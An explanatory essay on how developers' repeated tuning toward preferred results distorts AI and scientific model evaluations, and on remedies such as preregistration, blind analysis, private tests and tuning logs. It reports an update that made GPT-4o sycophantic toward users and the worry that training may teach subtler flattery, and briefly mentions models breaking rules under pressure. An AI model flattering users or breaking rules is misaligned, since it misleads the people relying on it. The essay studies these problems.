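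The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their score was more than 10% better than on held-out data, and the advantage disappeared when a second agent rebuilt the model from a short summary. So the reassuring result depends on the agent seeing only scores and making a normal effort to improve.

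Allouah and Duchi also found that the Ladder offers weaker protection when a leaderboard publishes results for several tasks, as many language-model leaderboards now do. A model can then be the best on some combination of tasks without being the best overall, and each new "best" reveals a little more about the hidden test. They attacked copies of four such leaderboards by submitting entries that sent each question at random to one of two existing models, then combining the entries by majority vote.

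When the attacker saw task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. This happened in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new records for the overall score. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, more than any ordinary team would make by hand, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem occurs in normal development.

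Training a model on the test questions distorts its score far more than choosing settings by score does. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that BART, a small older model, scored 92.0% on the general-knowledge test MMLU after such training, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the public leaderboard used for comparison. The studies of image benchmarks are no reason to worry less about this, because they covered developers who saw scores, not models that had memorised the answers.

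### The decision to release the GPT-4o update

A company can also have honest, varied test results and still weigh them wrongly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier. Its evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally favourable. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but their research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, was not yet part of the release checks. The expert testers who had doubts worried mainly about changes in tone and style.

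OpenAI then had to decide whether those subjective doubts alone justified holding back the update. It released it because the users in its trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Most of the favourable results had little bearing on the fault. A model would get about the same score on a mathematics test whether or not it flattered people, so the test's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and more tests like it would add almost nothing. Flattery could even raise users' approval. The testers' unease was probably the only evidence that was more likely if something was wrong with the model's manner, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may also have had doubts about updates that turned out well, and outsiders can't say how much weight these doubts deserved without knowing how often that happened.

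The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving. Besides rolling the update back, the company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Letting judgement override good metrics matters most for faults that nobody has yet thought to measure, since a new sycophancy test will not detect them.

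A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy. The forum post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the measurements. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

The trials are better evidence than the fixed messages, because developers can't tune a model to conversations that haven't happened yet. OpenAI still decided what counted as sycophancy in both. The post's author welcomes the improvement but worries that training against obvious flattery will teach models a subtler kind. If it did, a measure of obvious flattery would show the same fall in sycophancy.

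## What model builders owe the people who rely on their models

Most people who use a model can't repeat its developer's tests, so they depend on the developer to tell them what the model is good for and how hard anyone looked for faults. Earth scientists faced this problem decades before chatbots, when governments began using computer models to decide questions such as whether buried nuclear waste would stay where it was.

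### Why nobody can prove a model true

By the early 1990s, earth science modellers often called their models "verified" or "validated". *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) objected that verifying something means showing that it is true. People can do this only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside can change the answer. A groundwater model relies on scattered measurements and on assumptions about the rock between them, so it is never closed.

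A good fit to the data doesn't change this. If someone promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains, a friend who finds them at home revising can't conclude that it is raining, because there are other reasons to stay in. Similarly, a correct model would match the observations, but a wrong one might too, especially if two of its errors cancel. Oreskes and colleagues thought the same was true of many artificial intelligence models.

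Oreskes and colleagues criticise a common routine in which modellers tune a model to half of their data, compare it with the other half and call the comparison verification. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust it again, which makes the second half part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared a model's predictions with events, and the predictions were inaccurate in all five. An AI developer who fine-tunes a model after it fails a held-out test, then reports a pass on the same test, follows the same routine.

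They argue that when public safety is at stake, modellers must show how closely a model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends. They prefer to describe a model's fit as "good" or "poor", because those words invite questions that "validated" discourages. They also want scientists to be suspicious when asked to validate a predetermined result. For example, one group working on nuclear waste repositories had defined the first step of validation as developing a strategy to demonstrate compliance with the regulations.

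Modellers never agreed about validation. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists describing it as essential, possible and impossible. Part of the dispute is about words. Many engineers use "verification" for checking that a program does what its designers specified, and "validation" for checking that a model is accurate enough for a stated purpose. Both are possible, but somebody has to decide what is accurate enough. One hydrologist had suggested that if a model could never meet a performance criterion, modellers should change the criterion to something "more plausible yet still acceptable". Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable.

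### What the modellers' manifesto asks for

In June 2020, politicians were citing pandemic models to support policies they already favoured. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) responded with a manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They ask modellers to vary all the uncertain inputs together and publish the range of results. Modellers should also state the purpose and values behind a model, avoid needless complexity and false precision, and admit what they don't know.

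The manifesto's examples show what goes wrong otherwise. British modellers forecast 510,000 deaths if the government did nothing about COVID-19, but varying a single uncertain input moved the figure from 410,000 to 550,000. The US Department of Energy's model of the proposed Yucca Mountain waste site combined 286 smaller models to predict safety over a million years. Yet how long water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, so the rest of the detail added little.

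Saltelli and colleagues also want people to validate a model again whenever they use it for a new purpose with new stakeholders. A chatbot's developer can't do that, because users find new uses every day, but it can say which uses it has tested.

The manifesto's main weakness is that it relies on social norms for enforcement. Saltelli and colleagues concede that few infectious disease modellers have adopted their field's existing guidelines.

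### Deciding when to stop

Even a fully open developer has to decide when to stop tuning. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that such decisions involve value judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the possibility of a harmful error inductive risk.

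The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a model has a serious fault, H the harm of releasing it if it does, and D the cost of delaying it if it doesn't. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, or

p < D / (D + H).

If releasing a faulty model and delaying a sound one are equally bad, the company should release the model whenever the probability that it is faulty is below 50%. If releasing a faulty model is 99 times worse, the company should wait until that probability falls below 1%. Two teams with identical test results could therefore disagree about whether to keep tuning without either having misread the evidence. A team that stops tuning has in effect decided how much worse one mistake is than the other, whether or not anyone discussed it.

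Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a scientist who doesn't know which can't say how much certainty is enough. His argument is strong for chatbots, because a developer rarely knows whether someone wants a birthday poem or advice about medication. If developers published the probability of error, each user could decide how much risk of error to accept.

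Rudner had anticipated the objection, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the number is right. That isn't very convincing, since people can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their confidence. Heather Douglas gave a better answer in 2000, based on studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Before anyone can calculate a probability, pathologists have to decide whether to count borderline tissue as a tumour, and they risk making dioxin look too dangerous if they count it and too safe if they don't.

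AI developers make many choices like this. If staff decide that ten long answers are acceptable after all, they change the score, and any probability calculated from that score depends on their decision. A company must also decide whether to release the model, not just report a probability. Jeffrey's advice is still a good reason to publish as many of these choices as possible, so that people with more to lose can weigh them differently.

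Douglas argues that the harm of a mistake can justify demanding more evidence, but that wanting a particular answer is no reason to believe it. A company tuning a medical chatbot may therefore reasonably test it for longer than one that writes poems, but it can't use the same argument to stop testing as soon as the chatbot agrees with its staff.

### Independent challenge in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. In 2011, two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing these models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

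A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The people who validate a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. They need enough technical skill to criticise it and enough authority to make the developers respond. A bank can demonstrate that authority by pointing to models it changed after a review.

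The regulators also warned that users "are less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them", and told banks to seek criticism from people outside the business that uses the model. They wanted an independent review of any recalibration, and a comparison of the old and adjusted models against what later happened. Good results on data the developers had set aside could not replace that comparison. They also told banks to document all their modelling choices in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to follow.

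Within a year, such a system failed at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office, which had been exceeding its risk limits, introduced a new model for estimating how much it could lose on a bad day. The estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate investigation. The bank's reviewers had approved the model despite inadequate testing, and one of the model's spreadsheets divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The office later lost more than $6 billion. Osterrieder (2025) teaches the case, nicknamed the London Whale, as an example of traders modifying a model to reduce the risk it reported.

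The bank had independent reviewers, but they let through a change that gave the business the lower number it needed. One disaster doesn't show that the guidance failed generally, because the public seldom hears about bad models that reviewers stop. Its success is also hard to measure, because regulators applied it to nearly all large banks at once, leaving few comparable banks without it. The guidance did change what banks do. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, banks and their suppliers came to rely on it heavily.

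On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but is looser in most other respects. The regulators no longer ask for a review of every model at least once a year, or for independent review of recalibrations. They also dropped the warning about one-sided challenge. The new text mentions that managers may question a model "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected", and treats such questions only as useful feedback.

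Regulators will not criticize banks merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They wanted banks to match their checks to each model's risk, which is sensible, since a full yearly review of a minor model wastes effort. But the new guidance also drops the advice most relevant to tuning.

The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces plans to ask banks and others for information about their use of AI. For now, a bank that uses a chatbot has to design its own controls for it.

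### What AI developers have promised

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company is to have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of these. Banks have a similar arrangement, but the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

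In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

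The auditors' task is also narrow. They are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This helps find a model that breaks into other companies' computers, which the accord mentions, but it doesn't help when the designers' intention is the problem. If xAI meant Grok to name low fertility as the greatest threat to western civilisation, an auditor could correctly report that Grok worked as intended. Companies also choose their own auditors, which weakens the auditors' incentive to challenge them, and none of the reported commitments lets an auditor block a release.

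Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must describe their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For the most powerful models, they must also describe their evaluations and, where applicable, their alignment and fine-tuning. A voluntary code of practice asks developers of those models to give the AI Office a specification of how each model should behave, along with its system prompt.

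A regulator could learn a lot about a developer's tuning targets from these documents, but the public can't, because the Act requires developers to publish only one of them, a summary of their training data. The Act also doesn't specifically require companies to disclose how many versions they tried, or which results led them to change the model.

California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. In the report, the company must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and state how much outside evaluators were involved. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws focus on severe harms, so a company could comply without disclosing how it tuned a model's answers on subjects such as the minimum wage.

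None of these laws or promises requires a developer to publish its tuning history, meaning the targets, the changes it made in response to results, and the versions it abandoned. The EU's rules come closest, but they cover how the final model was built more than what the developer tried along the way.

### Secrecy and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of that history private. A full record would show competitors which rewards and training data worked, and which expensive experiments to avoid. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Staff who expect the public to read their notes may also write less candid ones. (Climate modellers had no such commercial secrets, and many still left their tuning undocumented.)

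These reasons don't apply equally to everything in the record. Revealing that a company tried ten versions and changed its scoring rule twice wouldn't help a competitor build anything. Yet in the earlier worked example, the number of versions alone determined whether a welcome answer should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 75% or only to 53%. A company could publish such facts and show the detailed record only to auditors and regulators who have promised confidentiality. California's law offers a precedent for withholding the rest from the public. It lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

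Banks often buy models whose makers won't reveal the code. In 2011, bank regulators told banks to ask the maker for evidence about the model's design, test results and limitations. If a bank still couldn't see inside the model, it was to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. Customers of AI companies can ask for the same evidence, though a small business has far less power to insist than a large bank.

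AI developers have less reason than banks did to object that documentation takes too much time. The regulators admitted in 2011 that it takes time and that the people who know a model best may not see the value of documenting it, so they told banks to reward staff for doing so. Software can automatically record most of an AI developer's training runs, prompt edits and test scores. People still have to write down why they made a change and what they expected to see, which takes a few minutes at the time but may be impossible a year later.

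How much a company owes its users should depend on what could go wrong. Bank regulators applied the same principle as Rudner when they matched the rigour of validation to the harm a model could do. A developer that changes a chatbot's sense of humour needs to tell users very little. But if the developer presents the chatbot's answer to a contested question as independent analysis, it should at least tell users that its staff kept adjusting the model until they liked the answer.

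## Methods that expose or limit tuning toward a result

Tuning is a loop in which developers look at an output, change something and look again until they are satisfied, then report the last version. Even if a company discloses this process afterwards, users still have to guess how much it affected the answer. Psychologists, physicists and climate scientists have found ways to interrupt the loop at different points, and AI developers could use most of them.

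### Registering the plan and the pilot work

Preregistration stops researchers from quietly changing their hypothesis or method once they see results, because they publicly commit to both before the data exist. The evidence for it comes mostly from studies of people. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated a large set of psychology studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. That fits the idea that registration curbs p-hacking, though researchers who choose to register may differ from those who don't.

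Vaccaro's 2026 template adapts preregistration to experiments with AI agents. Researchers record the exact model version, its settings and every prompt word for word. They say in advance how they will treat refusals and garbled replies. If an AI model will grade the replies, they register its version and instructions too. A team that plans to compare several models must list and report all of them. The plan can also be staged, for example by switching to harder questions if a pilot run scores above 90%.

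Researchers using the template also report how many prompts they tried during piloting, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Revising a prompt is not misconduct, but without this disclosure a researcher could search through thousands of versions, as in Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, register the one that best produced the expected result, and present a rerun as confirmation.

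John Horton and colleagues doubted that registration was worth the trouble "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that researchers need registration more when cost no longer limits their search for a result. Vaccaro is right about the danger, but the low cost also weakens registration, because someone can run the whole study, register it and then sign the template's statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, and has not tested whether the template changes what researchers report.

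### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, close this gap by having researchers commit to a model that nobody can use yet. Their protocol is meant for studies that use a language model to label or generate data, and it has four steps:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
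3. Wait for a company to release the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. It might name the model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues used two questions with known answers. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. The true share is presumably zero, since the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was how often the later day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The true answer is about half the time. They put both questions to 20 models from four companies in 11 configurations. Some configurations used leading prompts, and others changed only a technical setting or sent ten items at once. They counted a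 result as manufactured if it exceeded the true value by at least three percentage points.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% | 50% |
| Counts as a manufactured result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Manufactured results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Share of all usable results that reached the bar | 12% | 24% |

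Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the model released just before the registration, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

So about a quarter of the false results passed. If the next model confirms 90% of true effects and 27% of false ones, a confirmation is 3.3 times as likely for a real effect as for a false one, and should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 77%. That is useful evidence, but a 27% false-positive rate is far above the 5% that readers expect of a planned test.

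The last row of the table helps explain the remaining quarter. In the diary task, a configuration that had reached 53% on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time, barely more often than the 24% for all configurations. A judge who chose at random for each pair would reach 53% in 31% of cases. Because the threshold was so low, most of the diary results that carried over could be luck. Statistical significance would have required 59%, which only two results reached, and neither configuration reached it again on the next model. In the review task, a configuration that had worked once was about twice as likely as an average one to work on the next model (26% against 12%). However, successive models can share a fault, and waiting for the next model doesn't remove it. Sending ten reviews at once, for example, misled three models in a row.

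Waiting for new models without registering a plan would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result in at least one configuration. A researcher could also cheat by secretly registering several plans. If each false result has a 27% chance of carrying over, a researcher who registers five independent ones has a 79% chance that at least one will. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or publishing every plan after a delay.

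The protocol adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was about ten days. But it suits studies that use a model as a measuring instrument better than studies of the model itself. If researchers find that one model breaks rules under pressure and its successor doesn't, the finding about the first model may still be true.

### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

In a blind analysis, the people making the choices can't see how each choice affects the answer, so they can't tune toward the one they expect. In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation required the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked a machinist to make this angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and didn't learn the true figure until the rest of the work was finished. Dunnington had noticed that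 an experimenter can easily "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by looking for corrections that move the result in the desired direction.

Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, looked for signs that physicists had tuned their results toward accepted values. Four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940 were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. A later review suggested that investigators had hunted for errors until they got close to the accepted value and then stopped, which is the uneven scrutiny described earlier. Klein and Roodman also compared measurements of four quantities in particle physics with the average published before each one and with the modern value. The measurements fit the earlier averages better, with a misfit of 131 compared with 250 for the modern values, where chance alone would give about 83. This suggests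 tuning, but laboratories that shared a faulty technique would produce the same pattern, and Klein and Roodman chose the four quantities themselves.

They show how little bias it takes to create a discovery. Suppose an analysis starts with 2,500 events and applies ten filters, each of which should pass 90% of them. If the physicists set each filter so that it passes 1% more events than it should in the region of interest, they will see an excess of

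(1.01^10 − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9^10) ≈ 3.1

standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in a thousand tries.

In a blind analysis, physicists can hide the final number, the count of events, part of the data, or the events in the region where a signal would appear. A computer can hide the final number by adding a secret constant to it. The team chooses its filters and corrections, and a wider group in the collaboration reviews them, before anyone reveals what was hidden. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt the method, but admitted that researchers have little incentive to use it because it makes desirable results harder to get. They wanted studies of how well it works, since the case for it rests more on logic than on measured improvement.

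An AI evaluation team would need two roles, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* calls a data manager and an analyst. To compare a new chatbot with an old one, the manager mixes their answers and removes the chatbots' names. The analyst can then revise the scoring rules as often as they like, and the manager reveals the names and scores only when the rules are fixed. To test political balance, the manager could swap the parties' names in a random half of the answers, so the analyst can't tell which side a stricter rule would hurt.

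Blinding can fail if the analysts recognise a model by its style. The manager can check by asking them to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right much more than half the time, the blind isn't working. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind technique works when people accept or reject individual events by eye, which is close to what staff do when they read chatbot answers. Physicists who look only where they planned to can also miss a surprise, so Klein and Roodman suggest leaving part of the data open for exploration. The blind ends when the team sees the result, so if the developers dislike the result and retrain the model, they need new questions and a new blind.

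### Tests that outsiders keep

An outside group can write a test, keep the questions private and run it after the developer has finished tuning. The people who tuned the model then don't decide when it is good enough. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public benchmark and kept them private. Some models scored noticeably lower on the private version, but the leading models showed little sign of overfitting to the public one.

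A test owned by an outside organization isn't necessarily secret from the developer. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions. As a check, Epoch AI kept a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Running a test also exposes its questions to the developer, because they usually pass through the developer's servers.

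A private test wears out even if nobody leaks a question, because every score tells the developer something. Suppose the outsiders want all their scores to be within a margin ε of the model's true ability, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the developer submits k versions that it fixed in advance, a standard bound says that the test needs at most

n = ln(2k / δ) / (2ε²)

questions. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 questions for one version and 1,659 for 100. Testing many versions is therefore cheap, as long as no score influences the next version. Once scores do influence later versions, the guarantee no longer holds. The simplest way to restore it is to use fresh questions each time, which for 100 versions would take about 166,000. Ordinary developers do much less damage than this worst case allows, as the studies of reused image benchmarks found,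 but an outsider can't tell in advance which developers will be ordinary. The practical remedy is to report scores rarely and coarsely, perhaps only as a pass or a fail, and to retire questions on a schedule.

On contested questions, outsiders also expect certain answers. A test written by a company's critics would show whether the model satisfies those critics, so it helps to have more than one outside group write tests.

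### Who decides which versions are reasonable

A specification curve changes the last step of the loop by requiring analysts to report more than their preferred version of the analysis. The result still depends on which versions they consider reasonable, as the immigration dispute showed.

In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) try to make that choice more systematic. (Breznau helped produce one of the two curves in that dispute.) They first ask whether each version is defensible on its own, then whether the versions are equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well. For example, researchers can score a memory test by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a habit of answering "yes". Both are common, but they measure different things, so a curve that mixes them may show disagreement where there is none.

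Each of these decisions can change the result. Short and colleagues imagine an analysis with three ways of measuring something, two of cleaning the data, three statistical models and two methods of estimation, which makes 36 versions. Suppose 12 of the 36 find an effect, and none of those 12 uses a particular measure. If the analyst drops that measure as not equivalent to the others, 24 versions remain, and the share that find an effect rises from a third to a half. The analyst may be right to drop it, but Short and colleagues admit that experts, literature reviews and statistical thresholds all leave room for judgement. They recommend that analysts preregister the set of versions and their reasons for choosing it.

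Preregistering an AI evaluation would mean publishing the list of prompts, models and scoring rules before running any tests. A critic could still object that the list was too narrow, but not that the developer had chosen it for its results.

### Keeping every setting that passes

Most tuning ends with one winner. History matching, which rules out only the settings that observations contradict, keeps all the rest.

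Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023), in *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections*, applied it to the Paris climate model. They chose 18 uncertain parameters and 14 measures of the present climate, then ran the atmosphere with 250 random combinations of settings. From these runs they built emulators, the fast statistical imitations described earlier, which can predict the results of a huge number of other combinations. For each combination and measure they calculated

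implausibility = |predicted value − observed value| / √(tolerance² + emulator uncertainty²).

Suppose the planet absorbs 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, the tolerance is 4 and the emulator's uncertainty is 3, so the denominator is 5. A combination of settings that gives 252 watts scores 2.4, and one that gives 258 scores 3.6. Hourdin and colleagues ruled out combinations that scored above 3 on several measures. They then ran new simulations using some of the remaining combinations, improved the emulators and repeated the process. After three rounds and 630 simulations, they had nine versions of the model that matched the measures and had the right energy balance.

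They picked the four of the nine whose climate sensitivity seemed to differ most and ran them in the full model. Two had visible faults, such as too little cloud. The other two represented the present climate about as well as the official, hand-tuned version, but their sensitivities were 3.7 and 5.3 K, compared with 4.6 K for the official one. If the Paris team had found either of them first, it could reasonably have published that version instead. The tests of the present climate had not settled how much the model warms, but a reader who saw only the official version couldn't know that.

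History matching still depends on people to choose the measures and how large an error to tolerate, and a generous tolerance keeps nearly every setting. The method can also rule out every setting, as Xu, Williamson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Feature calibration for computer models*. That can be useful, because an ordinary search for the best setting would have returned one anyway. Modellers can lose this benefit if they then search for a single best setting. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes using history matching to set the allowed range of each parameter, then running an optimiser to pick the best combination within those ranges.

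### Several AI models that pass the same tests

Machine-learning researchers call the same problem underspecification, meaning that the tests a model passes do not determine how it behaves elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave it that name in 2020. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting values. The image classifiers in one group scored almost the same on the usual held-out test, but differed much more on pixelated or otherwise altered pictures. Models that read eye scans also differed more on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

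Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

In 2021, researchers released MultiBERTs, 25 separately trained versions of BERT, so that others could check whether a finding held for more than one version. A 2025 project, PolyPythias, trained 45 more versions of some small language models and found their development largely stable, with a few outliers. Random starting values may therefore matter less in some models than in others. Deliberate tuning choices, such as who judges the answers, could matter more.

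A chatbot developer could keep five versions, for example, tuned with different judges and different strengths of training, that all pass the company's tests. Staff would then ask all five about something the tuning didn't cover. If the tests concerned the minimum wage, the new questions might concern rent control. If three versions mainly described the benefits to tenants and two mainly described the harm to construction, the company would learn that passing its tests doesn't determine how a version answers the new questions, and that choosing which version to release also means choosing between those answers. Pre-training five models would cost too much, but fine-tuning one base model five ways costs far less, and companies already make many versions and discard them.

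Agreement among the five is less informative than disagreement. They share a base model and much of their training, so they can make the same errors, as successive models did in the peer review task.

### A tuning log for a fictional release

A tuning log doesn't stop developers from repeatedly testing and adjusting a system, but it shows readers how often they did so. In their 2017 survey of climate modelling, Hourdin and colleagues wrote that anyone comparing models on some measure needs to know whether the modellers had tuned to it. People comparing chatbots need the same information. Here is how a log might look for Harbour 3, an invented chatbot that answers questions about money and economic policy.

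| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Targets, set before round 1 | At least 95% correct on tax sums; at most 3% needless refusals; policy answers that cover both sides |
| Expected answer, written before round 1 | A moderate rise in the minimum wage costs few jobs |
| Rounds | 9 (4 of fine-tuning, 5 of changes to the system prompt) |
| Tests seen during tuning | 400 tax sums, 300 refusal questions and 100 policy questions, run on every version |
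| Changes to scoring | One, after round 5: staff allowed longer answers, then regraded every version blind |
| Tests held out | 600 tax sums written by an outside group, run once, on the final version |
| Versions made | 14 |
| Versions discarded | 11: seven for wrong sums, two for refusals, two for saying that a moderate rise costs many jobs |
| Versions kept | 3: one released, two stored for comparison |
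| Tax score, seen and held out | 96% and 91% |

The two tax scores differ by five points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap because the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points for tests of this size. Either the tuning fitted the seen questions too closely or the outsiders wrote harder ones. Running an older model that nobody had tuned to either set would help show which. Running the two stored versions on the outsiders' questions wouldn't settle it, because staff tuned both versions to the same seen test. Either way, 91% is the better guide to how Harbour 3 will do on a new customer's taxes, provided the outsiders' questions resemble the customer's.

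The entry on discarded versions matters most for Harbour 3's answer about the minimum wage. Five of the 14 versions met the targets for sums and refusals. Three of them gave the answer that staff expected, and staff rejected the other two for giving a different one. Harbour 3's answer is therefore no evidence that a moderate rise eliminates few jobs. The three-to-two split is slightly more informative, but it is still weak evidence because the five versions share a base model and judges. A reader could not have worked this out if the log had recorded only "11 versions discarded for quality reasons".

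A company can falsify a log or leave out an embarrassing round. Software that timestamps each training run and test score makes this harder, and an auditor can compare the log with those records. Neither the software nor the auditor can recover an expectation that nobody wrote down, so developers have to record what they expect before the first round starts.
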